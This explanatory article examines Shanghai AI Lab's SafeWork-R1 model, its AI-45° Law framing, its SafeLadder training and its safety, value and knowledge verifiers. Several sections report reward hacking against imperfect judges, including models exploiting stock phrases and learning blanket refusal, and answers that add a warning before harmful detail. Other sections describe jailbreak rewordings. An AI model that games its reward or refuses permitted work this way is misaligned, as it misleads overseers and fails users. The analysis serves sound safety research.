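# SafeWork-R1: Training Safety and Reasoning Together at Shanghai AI Laboratory

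## What SafeWork-R1 is and what its makers claim

SafeWork-R1 is an AI model that takes text and images and writes out its reasoning before answering. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institution, reported it on 24 July 2025 and posted a third version of the report on 7 August. The model has 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The laboratory made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B in four stages, using a method it calls SafeLadder. The laboratory aimed to improve safety and general ability together. Other researchers have reported a "safety tax", a loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training.

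The laboratory sums up its results in two figures, both relative gains averaged over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. (A rise from 40 to 60 is 20 percentage points but a relative gain of 50 per cent.) The technical report, *SafeWork-R1* (2025), claims in its abstract an "average improvement of 46.54%" on safety tests over the Qwen model from which training began. In a short summary of the work, *SafeWork-R1*, Wang (2025), one of the project's core leads, reports "an average 13.45% improvement across seven general benchmarks", which cover mathematics, science, examination questions and instruction following. The technical report's abstract also claims better safety than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading commercial models of the time, and credits SafeWork-R1 with "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities".

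Shanghai AI Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) builds large models and studies their risks. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it released Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with one trillion parameters, in February 2026. SafeWork-R1 belongs to the lab's safety research group, AI45. On the group's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Shanghai AI Lab says the group's mission is to "co-evolve the safety and capability of AI".

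The model's weights, the parameter values needed to run it, seem to have come out after the report. One reader commented under the report's Hugging Face listing to ask where the model was. The group has since uploaded the main model (AI45Research, *SafeWork-R1*) and a smaller model that judges the safety of answers (AI45Research, *SafeWork-RM-Safety-7B*). The *SafeWork-R1* model card (Shanghai AI Lab, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists four models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence: the main one and three related models built on InternVL3-78B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

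### One request, from question to answer

Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of acidic limescale remover and asks whether mixing them would get the bath cleaner. The mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas, so a good answer warns against mixing them and suggests a safer way to clean the bath.

SafeWork-R1's base model, the existing model from which its further training started, is Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The base model can already read labels and hold a conversation, and it may well get this question right. SafeWork-R1 differs in that it writes out its thinking before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the two bottles, the trace might cover what is written on the labels, how the chemicals react and what the person is trying to achieve.

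Two kinds of training produce such behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. For example, a person or a stronger model supplies a worked trace about household chemicals that ends in a sensible warning, and training adjusts the parameters to make similar text more likely. In reinforcement learning, which needs no worked example, the model writes several answers to the question about the bottles, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

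The scores come from a verifier, which is a program or a trained model. A verifier can check a sum against the known answer, but for the bottles somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like. The laboratory trained separate verifiers for safety, values and knowledge. Their quality matters because reinforcement learning cannot correct a fault that the verifier scores highly.

Safety training can fail in two ways. A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might not say which of two cleaning products removes limescale because the question mentions bleach. A model may also answer a harmful request because of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. Someone who wants to make chlorine gas might ask for the method as part of a story about a chemist. A model that refuses everything resists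 every jailbreak but is useless, so a score for jailbreak resistance means little without a score for over-refusal.

The example also gives some reason to think that safety and ability could improve together. A model must know how bleach reacts with acid to warn the person cleaning the bath, so safety depends partly on knowledge. But the storyteller wants the same chemistry, and knowing more of it does not help the model tell the two people apart.

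### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory had committed itself to improving safety and capability together before it produced SafeWork-R1. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from December 2024, proposed the principle that gives the AI45 group its name. All four of the paper's authors later took leading roles in the SafeWork-R1 project, including Bowen Zhou as scientific director.

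The AI-45° Law holds that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, which traces a 45° diagonal on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Yang and colleagues allow some movement around this line, but argue that AI development is now far below it. They call this condition "crippled AI", in which capability advances faster than safety and developers add safety measures afterwards to patch known faults.

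They draw two thresholds below the diagonal. The red line bounds the lower right of the graph, where capability far exceeds safety and the outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible. They take the dangers it covers from a list by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line is closer to the diagonal and gives an early warning. Basic testing would be enough until a model crosses it, after which stricter safeguards would be needed.

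Yang and colleagues discuss only the region below the 45° line. On its AI45 profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, Shanghai AI Lab adds that the long-run balance should not exceed 45° either, "to avoid constraining development". This implies that a model can be too safe for its ability, which makes sense if safety means restriction that leads to over-refusal. But the laboratory says elsewhere that safety is itself a kind of competence, and then it is harder to see why anyone would want less of it.

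Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a goal, and its authors say it is not being met. An empirical law, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, describes what happens, so contrary measurements count against it. The AI-45° Law's authors offer no measurements to support it and leave validation of their framework to future work. The SafeWork-R1 report adds two testable claims. The first is that safety and capability can rise together under a single training recipe, and one model that improves on both is enough to support it. The second is that each helps the other rise, and testing this requires comparing the full recipe with the same recipe minus one of its parts.

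The goal is easier to defend than the specific angle, because the angle depends on how safety and capability are scored. The slope of a line on this graph is the change in the safety score divided by the change in the capability score, Δs/Δc, and 45° means that this ratio equals 1. But each score is an average over a collection of tests, and the two collections have no common unit. If every safety score were halved, a series of models that ran along the diagonal would run at about 27° instead. Replacing an easy safety test with a hard one would move every model towards the red line, even though no model had changed. SafeWork-R1's headline gains of 46.54 in safety and 13.45 in capability give an angle of about 74°, though other benchmarks would have given a different one. The steeper angle is consistent with the law, because a model that starts below the diagonal has to climb more steeply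 than 45° to reach it.

A weaker reading, that capability should not grow without growth in safety, avoids the difficulty. The yellow and red lines can also work without the diagonal if each pairs a particular dangerous ability with the safeguards it requires, because that pairing needs no common unit.

Yang and colleagues add to the law a technical scheme called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Its three steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished between noticing an association, predicting the effect of an intervention, and reasoning about what would have happened under different circumstances.

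- The approximate alignment layer holds methods that fit a model to data about human values, supervised fine-tuning among them.
- The intervenable layer holds methods by which people or other models check and steer a system, such as reinforcement learning from feedback and research that alters a model's internal features to see what they do.
- The reflectable layer is for systems that examine their own decisions as they reason and consider what a different choice would have led to.

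A second scale grades trustworthiness in five levels: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Yang and colleagues put most language models of 2024 at the first level. They put OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at the second level and at the basic end of the reflectable layer, because its reasoning includes a preliminary check against policy.

The parallel with Pearl is loose, because a reasoning trace can contain the words "let me reconsider" even if the model never computed what would have followed from another choice. But the ladder does explain why SafeWork-R1's makers value "self-reflection" so highly, since it marks the top layer in their scheme.

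### From "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI"

Six weeks after the SafeWork-R1 report, the laboratory restated the law in firmer terms. Yang and colleagues had written that safety and capability "should ideally" advance in parallel. In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the two "must coevolve" along the diagonal, with only temporary deviations allowed. To support the complaint that safety lags, they use data from the ranking site aiben.ch to show that leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, score higher for capability than for safety. The problem of units applies here too, since a gap between two test averages depends on how hard each set of tests is.

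Their larger argument contrasts two approaches. "Make AI Safe" means improving safety after a model's development, through fine-tuning, guardrails and test attacks. "Make Safe AI" means building safety in. Sun and colleagues want this built-in safety to keep adapting, as an immune system does, and to provide both resistance to known threats and resilience, the ability to recover from unforeseen ones. In the system they propose, a fast model filters routine dangers and a slow model reasons about hard cases. A "safety wind tunnel", made up of an automated attacker and a verifier, keeps testing both.

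Sun and colleagues support the proposal with a proof by induction. M is the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe, and A_t is the system at step t. They assume that some first system A_t₀ satisfies M, and that there is an update procedure that turns any safe system into a more advanced one that is still safe. Every later system is then safe too. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption, and nobody knows how to find such a procedure. Sun and colleagues partly concede this by adding a "reset-and-recover" mechanism for systems that leave M, which would be unnecessary if the assumption held.

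*Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the argument under a new title at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The slides draw the 45° line on a plot of capability and safety scores, both running from 0.5 to 0.9. This gives the line an exact position, but it treats 0.7 on the capability tests as equivalent to 0.7 on the safety tests.

SafeWork-R1 is an awkward showpiece for this programme. SafeLadder starts from a model that Alibaba had already finished and changes it by further training, which is where Sun and colleagues locate "Make AI Safe". The laboratory's case for the other label, as Wang puts it, is that the recipe makes safety part of the model's reasoning ability instead of a filter added afterwards. How much there is in that distinction depends on what the training does. It has four stages:

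1. Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces teaches the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers.
2. M³-RL, the main reinforcement-learning stage, first trains general ability and then trains safety, values and general ability together, on both text and images.
3. Safe-and-efficient reinforcement learning favours shorter reasoning, on the theory that a long trace gives unsafe material more room to appear.
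4. Deliberative search reinforcement learning teaches the model to consult outside sources while it answers and to state how confident it is.

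## The three verifiers that score the model's answers

Three of SafeLadder's four stages use reinforcement learning, so the training depends heavily on the verifiers. When a question has an answer key, as a sum does, a short program can score the response. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

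Safety questions have no answer key, and scoring answers by keyword would misjudge some of them. Rewarding every answer that contains "I can't help with that" would also reward a refusal to explain how to clean a bath. Penalising every mention of chlorine gas would also penalise a warning against mixing bleach with limescale remover.

Some researchers have still tried to use rule-based rewards for safety. In *SafeGRPO* (2025), the model must tag the image, the text and the two together as safe or unsafe, and a program compares these tags with reference tags. The answer earns a reward only if the combined tag is correct and the model behaves accordingly. The rules are explicit, but someone still has to decide the correct tags for every training example. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a five-part reward in a rule-based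 style, but a trained model judges whether the answer is safe.

In *SafeWork-R1*, Shanghai AI Lab also calls rule-based verifiers "generally insufficient" by themselves, and it trained three models to judge the model's answers.

### The safety verifier

The safety verifier is the smallest of the three. The laboratory made it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by supervised fine-tuning. It takes a request, with or without an image, and a model's answer, and returns one of six labels.

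To get training data, the laboratory built a pipeline that generates, filters and checks risky image-question pairs. Gemini 2.0 and InternVL2.5-78B answered the questions, and human annotators labelled the answers. This produced 45,000 samples in 10 main risk categories and 400 subcategories. The laboratory added samples from two open safety datasets, JailbreakV and WildGuard, and some Chinese material, part translated and part written by hand. It also added 20,000 harmless requests from the ShareGPT dataset, with both compliant answers and refusals, to teach the verifier to recognise over-refusal.

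The model card that AI45Research published with the verifier contains the judging instructions. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a padlocked garden shed and asks how to open it without the key. The person may have lost the key or may be planning a burglary. These answers would fit the six labels:

| Label | An answer that fits it |
|---|---|
| Safe with refusal | Declines to discuss opening locks |
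| Safe with warning | Points out that forcing someone else's lock is a crime, then says that an owner can have the padlock cut off |
| Safe without risk | Suggests a locksmith, or asking whoever holds the spare key |
| Unsafe | Gives a quiet way to defeat the lock and never raises the question of whose shed it is |
| Unnecessary refusal | Declines to discuss opening locks |
| Illogical completion | Explains how to repaint the shed |

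The instructions divide requests into "harmful/risky" and "normal/safe", with no category in between. Refusal appears under both, as correct for harmful requests and as a fault for safe ones. The verifier therefore has to classify the request before it can classify the answer, and in the shed example, the photograph and the question don't make clear which group the request belongs to.

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety judges from Alibaba, has a "Controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ, and the user can choose to count these cases as safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), public test sets use different standards, so counting the cases as unsafe fits one set better and counting them as safe fits another. Some of the errors reported for a verifier may therefore be disagreements over policy.

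The laboratory compared its safety verifier with nine other models on five test sets. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Safety verifier | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without judge training | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ch3ef | 93.2 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 94.0 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| The laboratory's own | 85.7 | 71.7 | 77.9 |
| VLGuard | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SIUO | 88.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

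The verifier scores highest on three sets, but by less than one point on two of them. It has a clear lead only on the laboratory's own set, where it still gets about one in seven verdicts wrong. WildGuardTest is not a fully independent test either, because the training data included WildGuard samples.

The verifier is clearly weak on SIUO, short for "safe inputs but unsafe output". Each question pairs an image and a text that are harmless separately but risky together, which a verifier for images and text should be good at judging. Only GPT-4.1 scored lower. The result may be less bad than it looks, because a high score on SIUO need not indicate good judgement. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a judge from Meta, reached 96.4% on SIUO and 100% on VLGuard, but its F1 score on the laboratory's own set was only 40.7%. F1 falls when a judge misses many cases or raises many false alarms. A judge that heavily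 favours one verdict could produce this pattern.

In describing the training data, the laboratory writes that its list of risk categories ensures "consistency between the generated data and evaluation benchmarks". The verifier therefore rewarded SafeWork-R1 for doing well on the kinds of risk that the benchmarks test, which makes a gain on those benchmarks weaker evidence about dangers outside the list. The overlap may be innocent, since the verifier and the benchmarks should cover the same kinds of danger if both are meant to be comprehensive. The quoted sentence does not name the benchmarks, and nothing in it implies that test questions got into the training data.

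### The value verifier

The laboratory worked with experts from the humanities and social sciences on a taxonomy of values, divided into domains and topics, that covers more than 70 kinds of situation. It used GPT-4o to write stories in which values conflict, then turned these into questions. It took pictures for them from image generators and Google searches, prepared several answers to each question and added jailbreak phrasing to some of the texts. It dropped questions that existing models answered correctly, which makes the set harder than ordinary use. The laboratory used other models and human reviewers to cut 140,000 candidates to 80,000.

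Each example has the label "good" or "bad". An answer is good only if it fits the intended values and, when the request is malicious, steers the conversation towards something constructive. If the person at the shed has said outright that it belongs to a neighbour, the safety verifier labels a bare refusal "safe with refusal", but the value verifier should label it "bad". This difference encourages the model to do more than refuse.

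The laboratory trained this verifier from Qwen2.5-VL-72B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each output's score with the average for its group. The verifier outputs a verdict with reasoning, and a program can check the verdict against the example's known label.

The finished verifier works in two modes. In one, it writes out its reasoning and then its verdict, which helps people see why it flagged an answer. In the other, it skips the reasoning and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the laboratory says comes from the probability of the word "good".

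The sample code in AI45Research's *SafeWork-RM-Value-72B*, the verifier's model card, instead divides the model's raw score for "good" by the sum of the raw scores for "good" and "bad", without first converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores were 20 and 10, the code would return 0.67, although the probability of "good" over "bad" would be above 0.999. With raw scores of 5 and 1, it would return 0.83, a higher number for a less certain verdict. The laboratory may have used different code in training.

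The value verifier averages 88.2% across all its tests, against 77.1% for the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the laboratory's own test set of 8,000 samples, it scores 93.5% and its base model scores 68.7%. On six public benchmarks, the verifier scores 84.6% and the base model 76.8%, so the gain from training is about a third as large. The models score about the same on one public benchmark, MoralBench, where the verifier gets 61.4% and GPT-4o gets 60%. On FLAMES, a Chinese test of values, the verifier gets 95%, 22 points above the next best model.

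Writing out the reasoning made almost no difference to the verifier's accuracy (88.1% with it, 88.2% without). Skipping it is convenient for training, which needs a very large number of scores. But the result also suggests that the written reasons may have little to do with how the verifier reaches its verdict.

### The knowledge verifier

Science and mathematics questions usually have an answer key, but the laboratory objects to relying on it because that rewards lucky guesses. A model that reasons badly but picks the right option in a multiple-choice question earns full marks, and training then makes the bad reasoning more likely.

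The knowledge verifier is supposed to prevent this by taking confidence into account. The laboratory collected about 120,000 questions in ten disciplines, had Qwen2.5-VL-72B answer each one several times, and kept only the questions on which its answers varied. Three different language models then answered those questions. Each response received one label for correctness and another for confidence, which the laboratory estimated from the consistency of repeated samples. If a model gives the same answer in nine attempts out of ten, it is presumably certain. If the answer turns up in three attempts out of ten, it is closer to a guess. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

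The laboratory used these labels to make training pairs. The positive example is always correct and certain. The negative example can be wrong and certain, wrong and uncertain, or, unusually, correct and uncertain. *ConfClip* (2025), which describes a related method, defends marking down correct but uncertain answers by analogy with a student who gets a question right without much confidence. It argues that the student was probably lucky, so the reasoning does not deserve the full reward. But *ConfClip* only reduces the reward for such answers and penalises confident mistakes most, while the laboratory's pairs use correct but uncertain answers as negative examples, as they do wrong answers.

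Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, and an ordinary answer key produces many of them. But consistency is only an indirect measure of validity. A model can repeat the same faulty argument ten times, or find a sound argument for a hard problem only once in ten attempts, and it has the most to learn from that one success. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A penalty for uncertainty is likely to lower the scores of correct answers more on hard problems too.

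The laboratory trained the knowledge verifier in two sizes and tested both on the knowledge questions in three benchmarks for models that judge answers. Each question comes with a better and a worse answer. The verifier scores each answer without seeing the other, and passes if the better one scores higher. The large version averages 68.1% and the small one 57.3%, compared with 64.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 52.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These are improvements on a hard form of the test, but the large version still fails on almost a third of the pairs, while random scores would fail on half.

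### What happens when a model trains against an imperfect judge

If a verifier accepts an answer that fails the task, training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls these answers "accepted errors". As they become more common, the average reward can rise while the model gets worse at what its developers wanted. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

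A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to the danger. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi show that if the errors are random, the average gap in reward between a good and a bad answer is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A verifier that accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones has J = 0.7. It still pushes the model in the right direction, but less strongly. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models tolerate fewer wrong rewards. For example, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong.

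Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn the pattern. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models that act as judges have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. Single symbols and stock phrases led Qwen2.5-72B to approve worthless answers 67% of the time on average, and a model trained against a judge with this flaw wrote little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. The safety verifier's "illogical completion" label should catch anything so crude, but the verifier's errors could still follow a subtler pattern, which its 85.7% accuracy would not reveal.

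Some evidence is more reassuring. A flaw in a verifier does harm only if the model produces answers that exploit it during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model fell into any of 14 known families of hacks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a small model was trained against seven deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier was used to measure the true score. Verifiers that gave wrong scores but ranked the answers correctly did no damage, and these included a language model acting as judge. But the tasks in that study had exact rules to check answers against, which safety lacks.

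The strength of the judge also matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against the weak judge GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined, as scored by a panel of stronger models. At the start, about 39% of the points it newly gained from the weak judge were undeserved, and that share grew by about 25 percentage points. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the model was still improving when training stopped. SafeWork-R1's safety verifier has about a tenth as many parameters as the model it scores. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, it had specialised training, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

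In safety training, the easiest pattern for a model to find is refusal. When the developers of Qwen3Guard rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers that their judge considered safe, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. They then penalised refusals and added a score for helpfulness, and the rate dropped to 5.3%. An independent judge rated 86.5% of the new model's answers safe, down from 99.7% under the simple reward but far above the original 47.5%. This supports using an "unnecessary refusal" label. The developers did not use their own judge for the final safety measurements, because the model had been trained to score well with it. Shanghai AI Lab, however, used its safety verifier as the judge in its attack tests.

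In the study closest to SafeWork-R1's situation, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models of four sizes to answer or refuse requests with images, and had a much larger model judge the results. With a crude reward that favoured refusal, the smallest model's reward rose steadily as the quality of its answers fell, and the judge classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking. On ambiguous requests like the one about the shed, the figure was 48.1%. A bigger model and a better reward both helped. Even with the best combination, 11.9% of answers still showed reward hacking, and 26.4% were worse than before reinforcement learning, although average quality had improved.

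Yao and colleagues also rewarded the models for citing evidence in the image. Hacking rose slightly when a keyword check verified the evidence, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest model, and fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a capable model verified it. This only weakly supports the laboratory's decision to train its judges, because the differences are small and the keyword check was used on safety questions while the model judge was used on questions about charts.

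When the laboratory's researchers read some of the dialogues from the attack tests, they found that SafeWork-R1 tends to add more warnings and cautionary remarks, and that the safety verifier had not given correspondingly high harm scores to some answers with harmful content. The "safe with warning" label may explain this. An answer that begins with a warning and then supplies the dangerous detail contains the warning that the label describes, and if the verifier often accepts such answers, reinforcement learning will produce more of them. The laboratory treats the mismatch as a limitation of its evaluation method, but the same verifier supplied rewards during training, so the limitation may have affected the model too.

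## Learning to reason, then learning safety and ability together

A verifier can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B never wrote a careful trace about the bleach and the limescale remover, reinforcement learning could not make such traces more likely. In *CPGD*, the paper behind SafeWork-R1's reinforcement-learning algorithm, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier training largely determines which responses a model can explore, and that reinforcement learning then helps it pick the best of them. SafeLadder therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces.

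### Imitating worked reasoning

The laboratory started with reasoning traces from open datasets in fields such as advanced mathematics and logic. It got many more by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the reasoning that a stronger teacher model writes out as it solves problems. *SafeWork-R1* does not list the teachers, but it cites a public Chinese dataset of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

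Some of the teacher models accepted only text, so for problems with images, the laboratory first converted the important visual information into structured text. A drawing of a triangle might become "right angle at B, AB = 3, BC = 4, find AC", which a text-only teacher can solve. But the teacher never receives anything the description leaves out. This matters little in geometry, where a few facts determine the answer, but it could matter more for safety, where the crucial detail may look incidental.

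In *COSMO-RL*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Shanghai AI Lab, describe the same fine-tuning and main reinforcement-learning stage as SafeWork-R1's. Their model, CoSMo-R1, started from the same Qwen model and has exactly the same scores as SafeWork-R1 on five general benchmarks, so the two are presumably closely related. In one of the paper's examples, a user provides a picture of a judge, wants to buy something "from him" and asks how to raise the subject politely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave general tips on buying things. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B that had received only the supervised fine-tuning recognised the judge but still drafted a polite opening. CoSMo-R1, which had also received reinforcement learning, considered in its trace whether offering a judge money might be bribery. This is one hand-picked case, but it suggests that learning to write long traces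 does not by itself make a model notice danger.

The laboratory also prompted the teacher models to use particular kinds of reasoning, such as inferring the most likely explanation and reflecting on their own thinking. For the hardest problems, it had several models work together to correct mistakes and explore different branches of a solution.

It then filtered the results in three steps:

1. It discarded traces that failed a check. If the question had a known answer, as in mathematics or coding, a program or a language model compared the trace's answer with it. Otherwise a reward model scored several responses, and the laboratory kept only the best.
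2. It removed repetitive or incoherent reasoning steps, which it found by comparing the words and meanings of passages.
3. It counted how often each pattern of reasoning occurred, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts or testing a hypothesis, and added examples of the rare ones. One aim was to stop the model from falling into loops of unproductive reflection.

Checking against a known answer does not filter out lucky guesses, which is the laboratory's own objection to relying on answer keys. The later steps would catch incoherent text, but not a fluent argument with a false step. The laboratory does not report the number of traces or the share from each subject, so outsiders could not rebuild the dataset from the description.

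The laboratory describes its stage-one traces in terms of reasoning skill and hardly mentions safety. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the usual approach as fine-tuning reasoning models on safe reasoning, often distilled from a stronger model, and then applying reinforcement learning with safety rewards. Some of the laboratory's stage-one traces may still have dealt with risky requests, because Ding and colleagues say that their data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included such prompts, but they don't say which stage used them.

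Leaving most of the safety work to reinforcement learning is defensible. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning for safety gives unstable gains, weakens reasoning and carries over poorly from one model to another, while reinforcement learning improves both safety and reasoning. But the model may become less safe while it is learning to reason. *Teach to Reason Safely* finds that reasoning models for images and text are more likely to produce harmful content, partly because they rely less on the image and partly because their reasoning follows unsafe patterns.

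One of the three sister models skipped stage one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had already learned from a teacher's traces before the laboratory got hold of it, so its training began with M³-RL. (How much of SafeWork-R1's gain in ability comes from distillation is a question for the benchmark scores.)

### General ability first

The three Ms in M³-RL stand for multimodal, multitask and multiobjective. The training begins with a general phase, then a mixed phase adds safety and values.

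The laboratory gives two main reasons for starting with reasoning and adding safety later. It observed that safety tends to deteriorate when a model trains on complex tasks after safety training. It also argues that a more capable model understands instructions better and can avoid unsafe or biased answers in complicated situations. The laboratory keeps general tasks in the mixed phase to stop the easier safety tasks from overwriting what the model learned before.

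The argument about ability is plausible, and the example of the judge's picture fits it, since a model has to work out who "him" is and what the money would be for. But the argument also fits a plan that mixes everything from the start, because the model would become more capable during that training too.

The laboratory gives no measurements of the forgetting it observed. Outside evidence suggests that forgetting depends on the kind of training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make models less safe even when the training data are harmless. It also reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without this loss. If the general phase had used only answer keys, training safety first might have been harmless. But Ding and colleagues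 say that a language model scored the answers to general questions for completeness, coherence and relevance, which is closer to human feedback than to an answer key.

If forgetting is a real danger, it should also be a concern in stage four, the last stage of SafeLadder, which trains the model to search for facts after the safety training is over. The laboratory describes rewards for accuracy and confidence in that stage, but none for safety.

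*SafeWork-R1* does not compare this training order with any other. It includes a graph showing safety and capability rising together across successive versions of the model, but one training run cannot show how a different run would have gone. A proper test would train three copies of the fine-tuned model on the same data, one with the general phase first, one with safety first, and one with everything mixed throughout. If the mixed version did just as well, a separate general phase would be unnecessary.

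Ding and colleagues write that their ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time, confirm the need for "staged optimization". Their table of ablations has no row that changes the order of general and safety training, but it does compare training on images and text together with training on one and then the other. They tested this on MSSBench, a set of 1,960 pairs of images and text, half showing safe situations and half unsafe ones. CoSMo-R1, trained on both together, responded properly to 86.5% of the safe situations and 55.3% of the unsafe ones. The figures were 98.2% and 23.3% with images first, and 96.0% and 32.0% with text first. The models trained in sequence answered almost everything, including much that they should not have. This supports mixing, and so the mixed phase, but it is not evidence for having a separate general phase before it.

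### Four rewards in one sum

During M³-RL, each answer receives a single number, which is a weighted sum of four parts:

R = w₁ R(visual focus) + w₂ R(helpful) + w₃ R(format) + w₄ R(task)

Ding and colleagues explain how each part works in their version:

- Visual focus: Qwen2.5-VL-72B checks whether the answer mentions the key elements of the image. Mentions raise the score and omissions lower it.
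- Helpfulness: Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores how informative the answer is and how well it handles risk.
- Format: a program checks that the answer has its reasoning in a marked section. The answer gets full marks if the pattern occurs exactly once, and otherwise nothing.
- Task: the safety, value or knowledge verifier scores the answer, depending on the kind of question. For general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B does it.

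If SafeWork-R1's training used the same judges, the untrained base model graded the model being trained on visual focus, helpfulness and general questions. Training would then not correct any mistake that the base model cannot recognise. The value verifier might also miss such mistakes, because the laboratory built it from the same base model.

The laboratory says only that it set the weights to "comparable scales" so that no part would dominate. It has not published the numbers that determine which answer training favours when the parts conflict. In an invented scoring of the padlocked shed example, each part runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is 1. An answer that describes the shed accurately and then explains how to defeat the lock might score 1 for visual focus, 0.5 for helpfulness, 1 for format and 0 for safety, for a total of 2.5. A short refusal might score 0, 0.3, 1 and 1, for a total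 of 2.3, so training would favour the unsafe answer. If the safety part had a weight of 2, the refusal would score 3.3 and training would favour it instead. The laboratory also does not say how the safety verifier's six labels become a score, or what share of the questions in the mixed phase concerned safety.

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of removing two of the parts. The table shows the percentage of MSSBench situations that each version of CoSMo-R1 handled properly.

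| Version | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 86.5 | 55.3 | 70.9 |
| Without visual focus | 89.2 | 38.5 | 63.8 |
| Without helpfulness | 94.2 | 44.0 | 69.1 |
| Without either | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

In Ding and colleagues' results, the version without visual focus did worse on unsafe situations and slightly better on safe ones, which is the opposite of the excessive caution they describe in their text. Looking at the picture seems to help the model notice danger, which agrees with the finding in *Teach to Reason Safely* about neglected images.

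The bottom row shows that without either reward, the model became much more cautious, yet its average was only half a point lower than with both. So the two rewards together may have changed how readily the model answers more than how well it tells safe situations from unsafe ones. That change could still be useful, because a model that mishandles 30% of harmless requests would annoy its users.

Small differences in these ablations are not very reliable. The same table gives CoSMo-R1 a score of 82.8 on FLAMES, the Chinese test of values, while the paper's main results give it 65.3. On Olympiad problems, the two scores are 64.3 and 59.9. Either the model or the scoring must have changed.

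### Reworded harmful requests

To prepare the model for jailbreaks, the laboratory automatically rewrote unsafe questions, for example by replacing words with synonyms or restructuring sentences, and trained the model on the results. It chose not to train a second model to search for successful jailbreak prompts because of the cost. Rewriting questions in advance is a limited substitute because the set is fixed, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and adapt.

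For requests with images, the laboratory used GPT-4o to pick out the parts of the picture relevant to the question. This should help the model connect the text to the picture, which it has to do when, for example, the text mentions only "him" and the picture shows a judge.

### How CPGD changes the model

Once an answer has a reward, an algorithm uses it to calculate how much to change the model. For M³-RL, the laboratory used Clipped Policy Gradient Optimization with Policy Drift (CPGD), which Liu and colleagues had published two months earlier. Several of them also worked on SafeWork-R1. The "policy" is the model, viewed as assigning a probability to each possible response.

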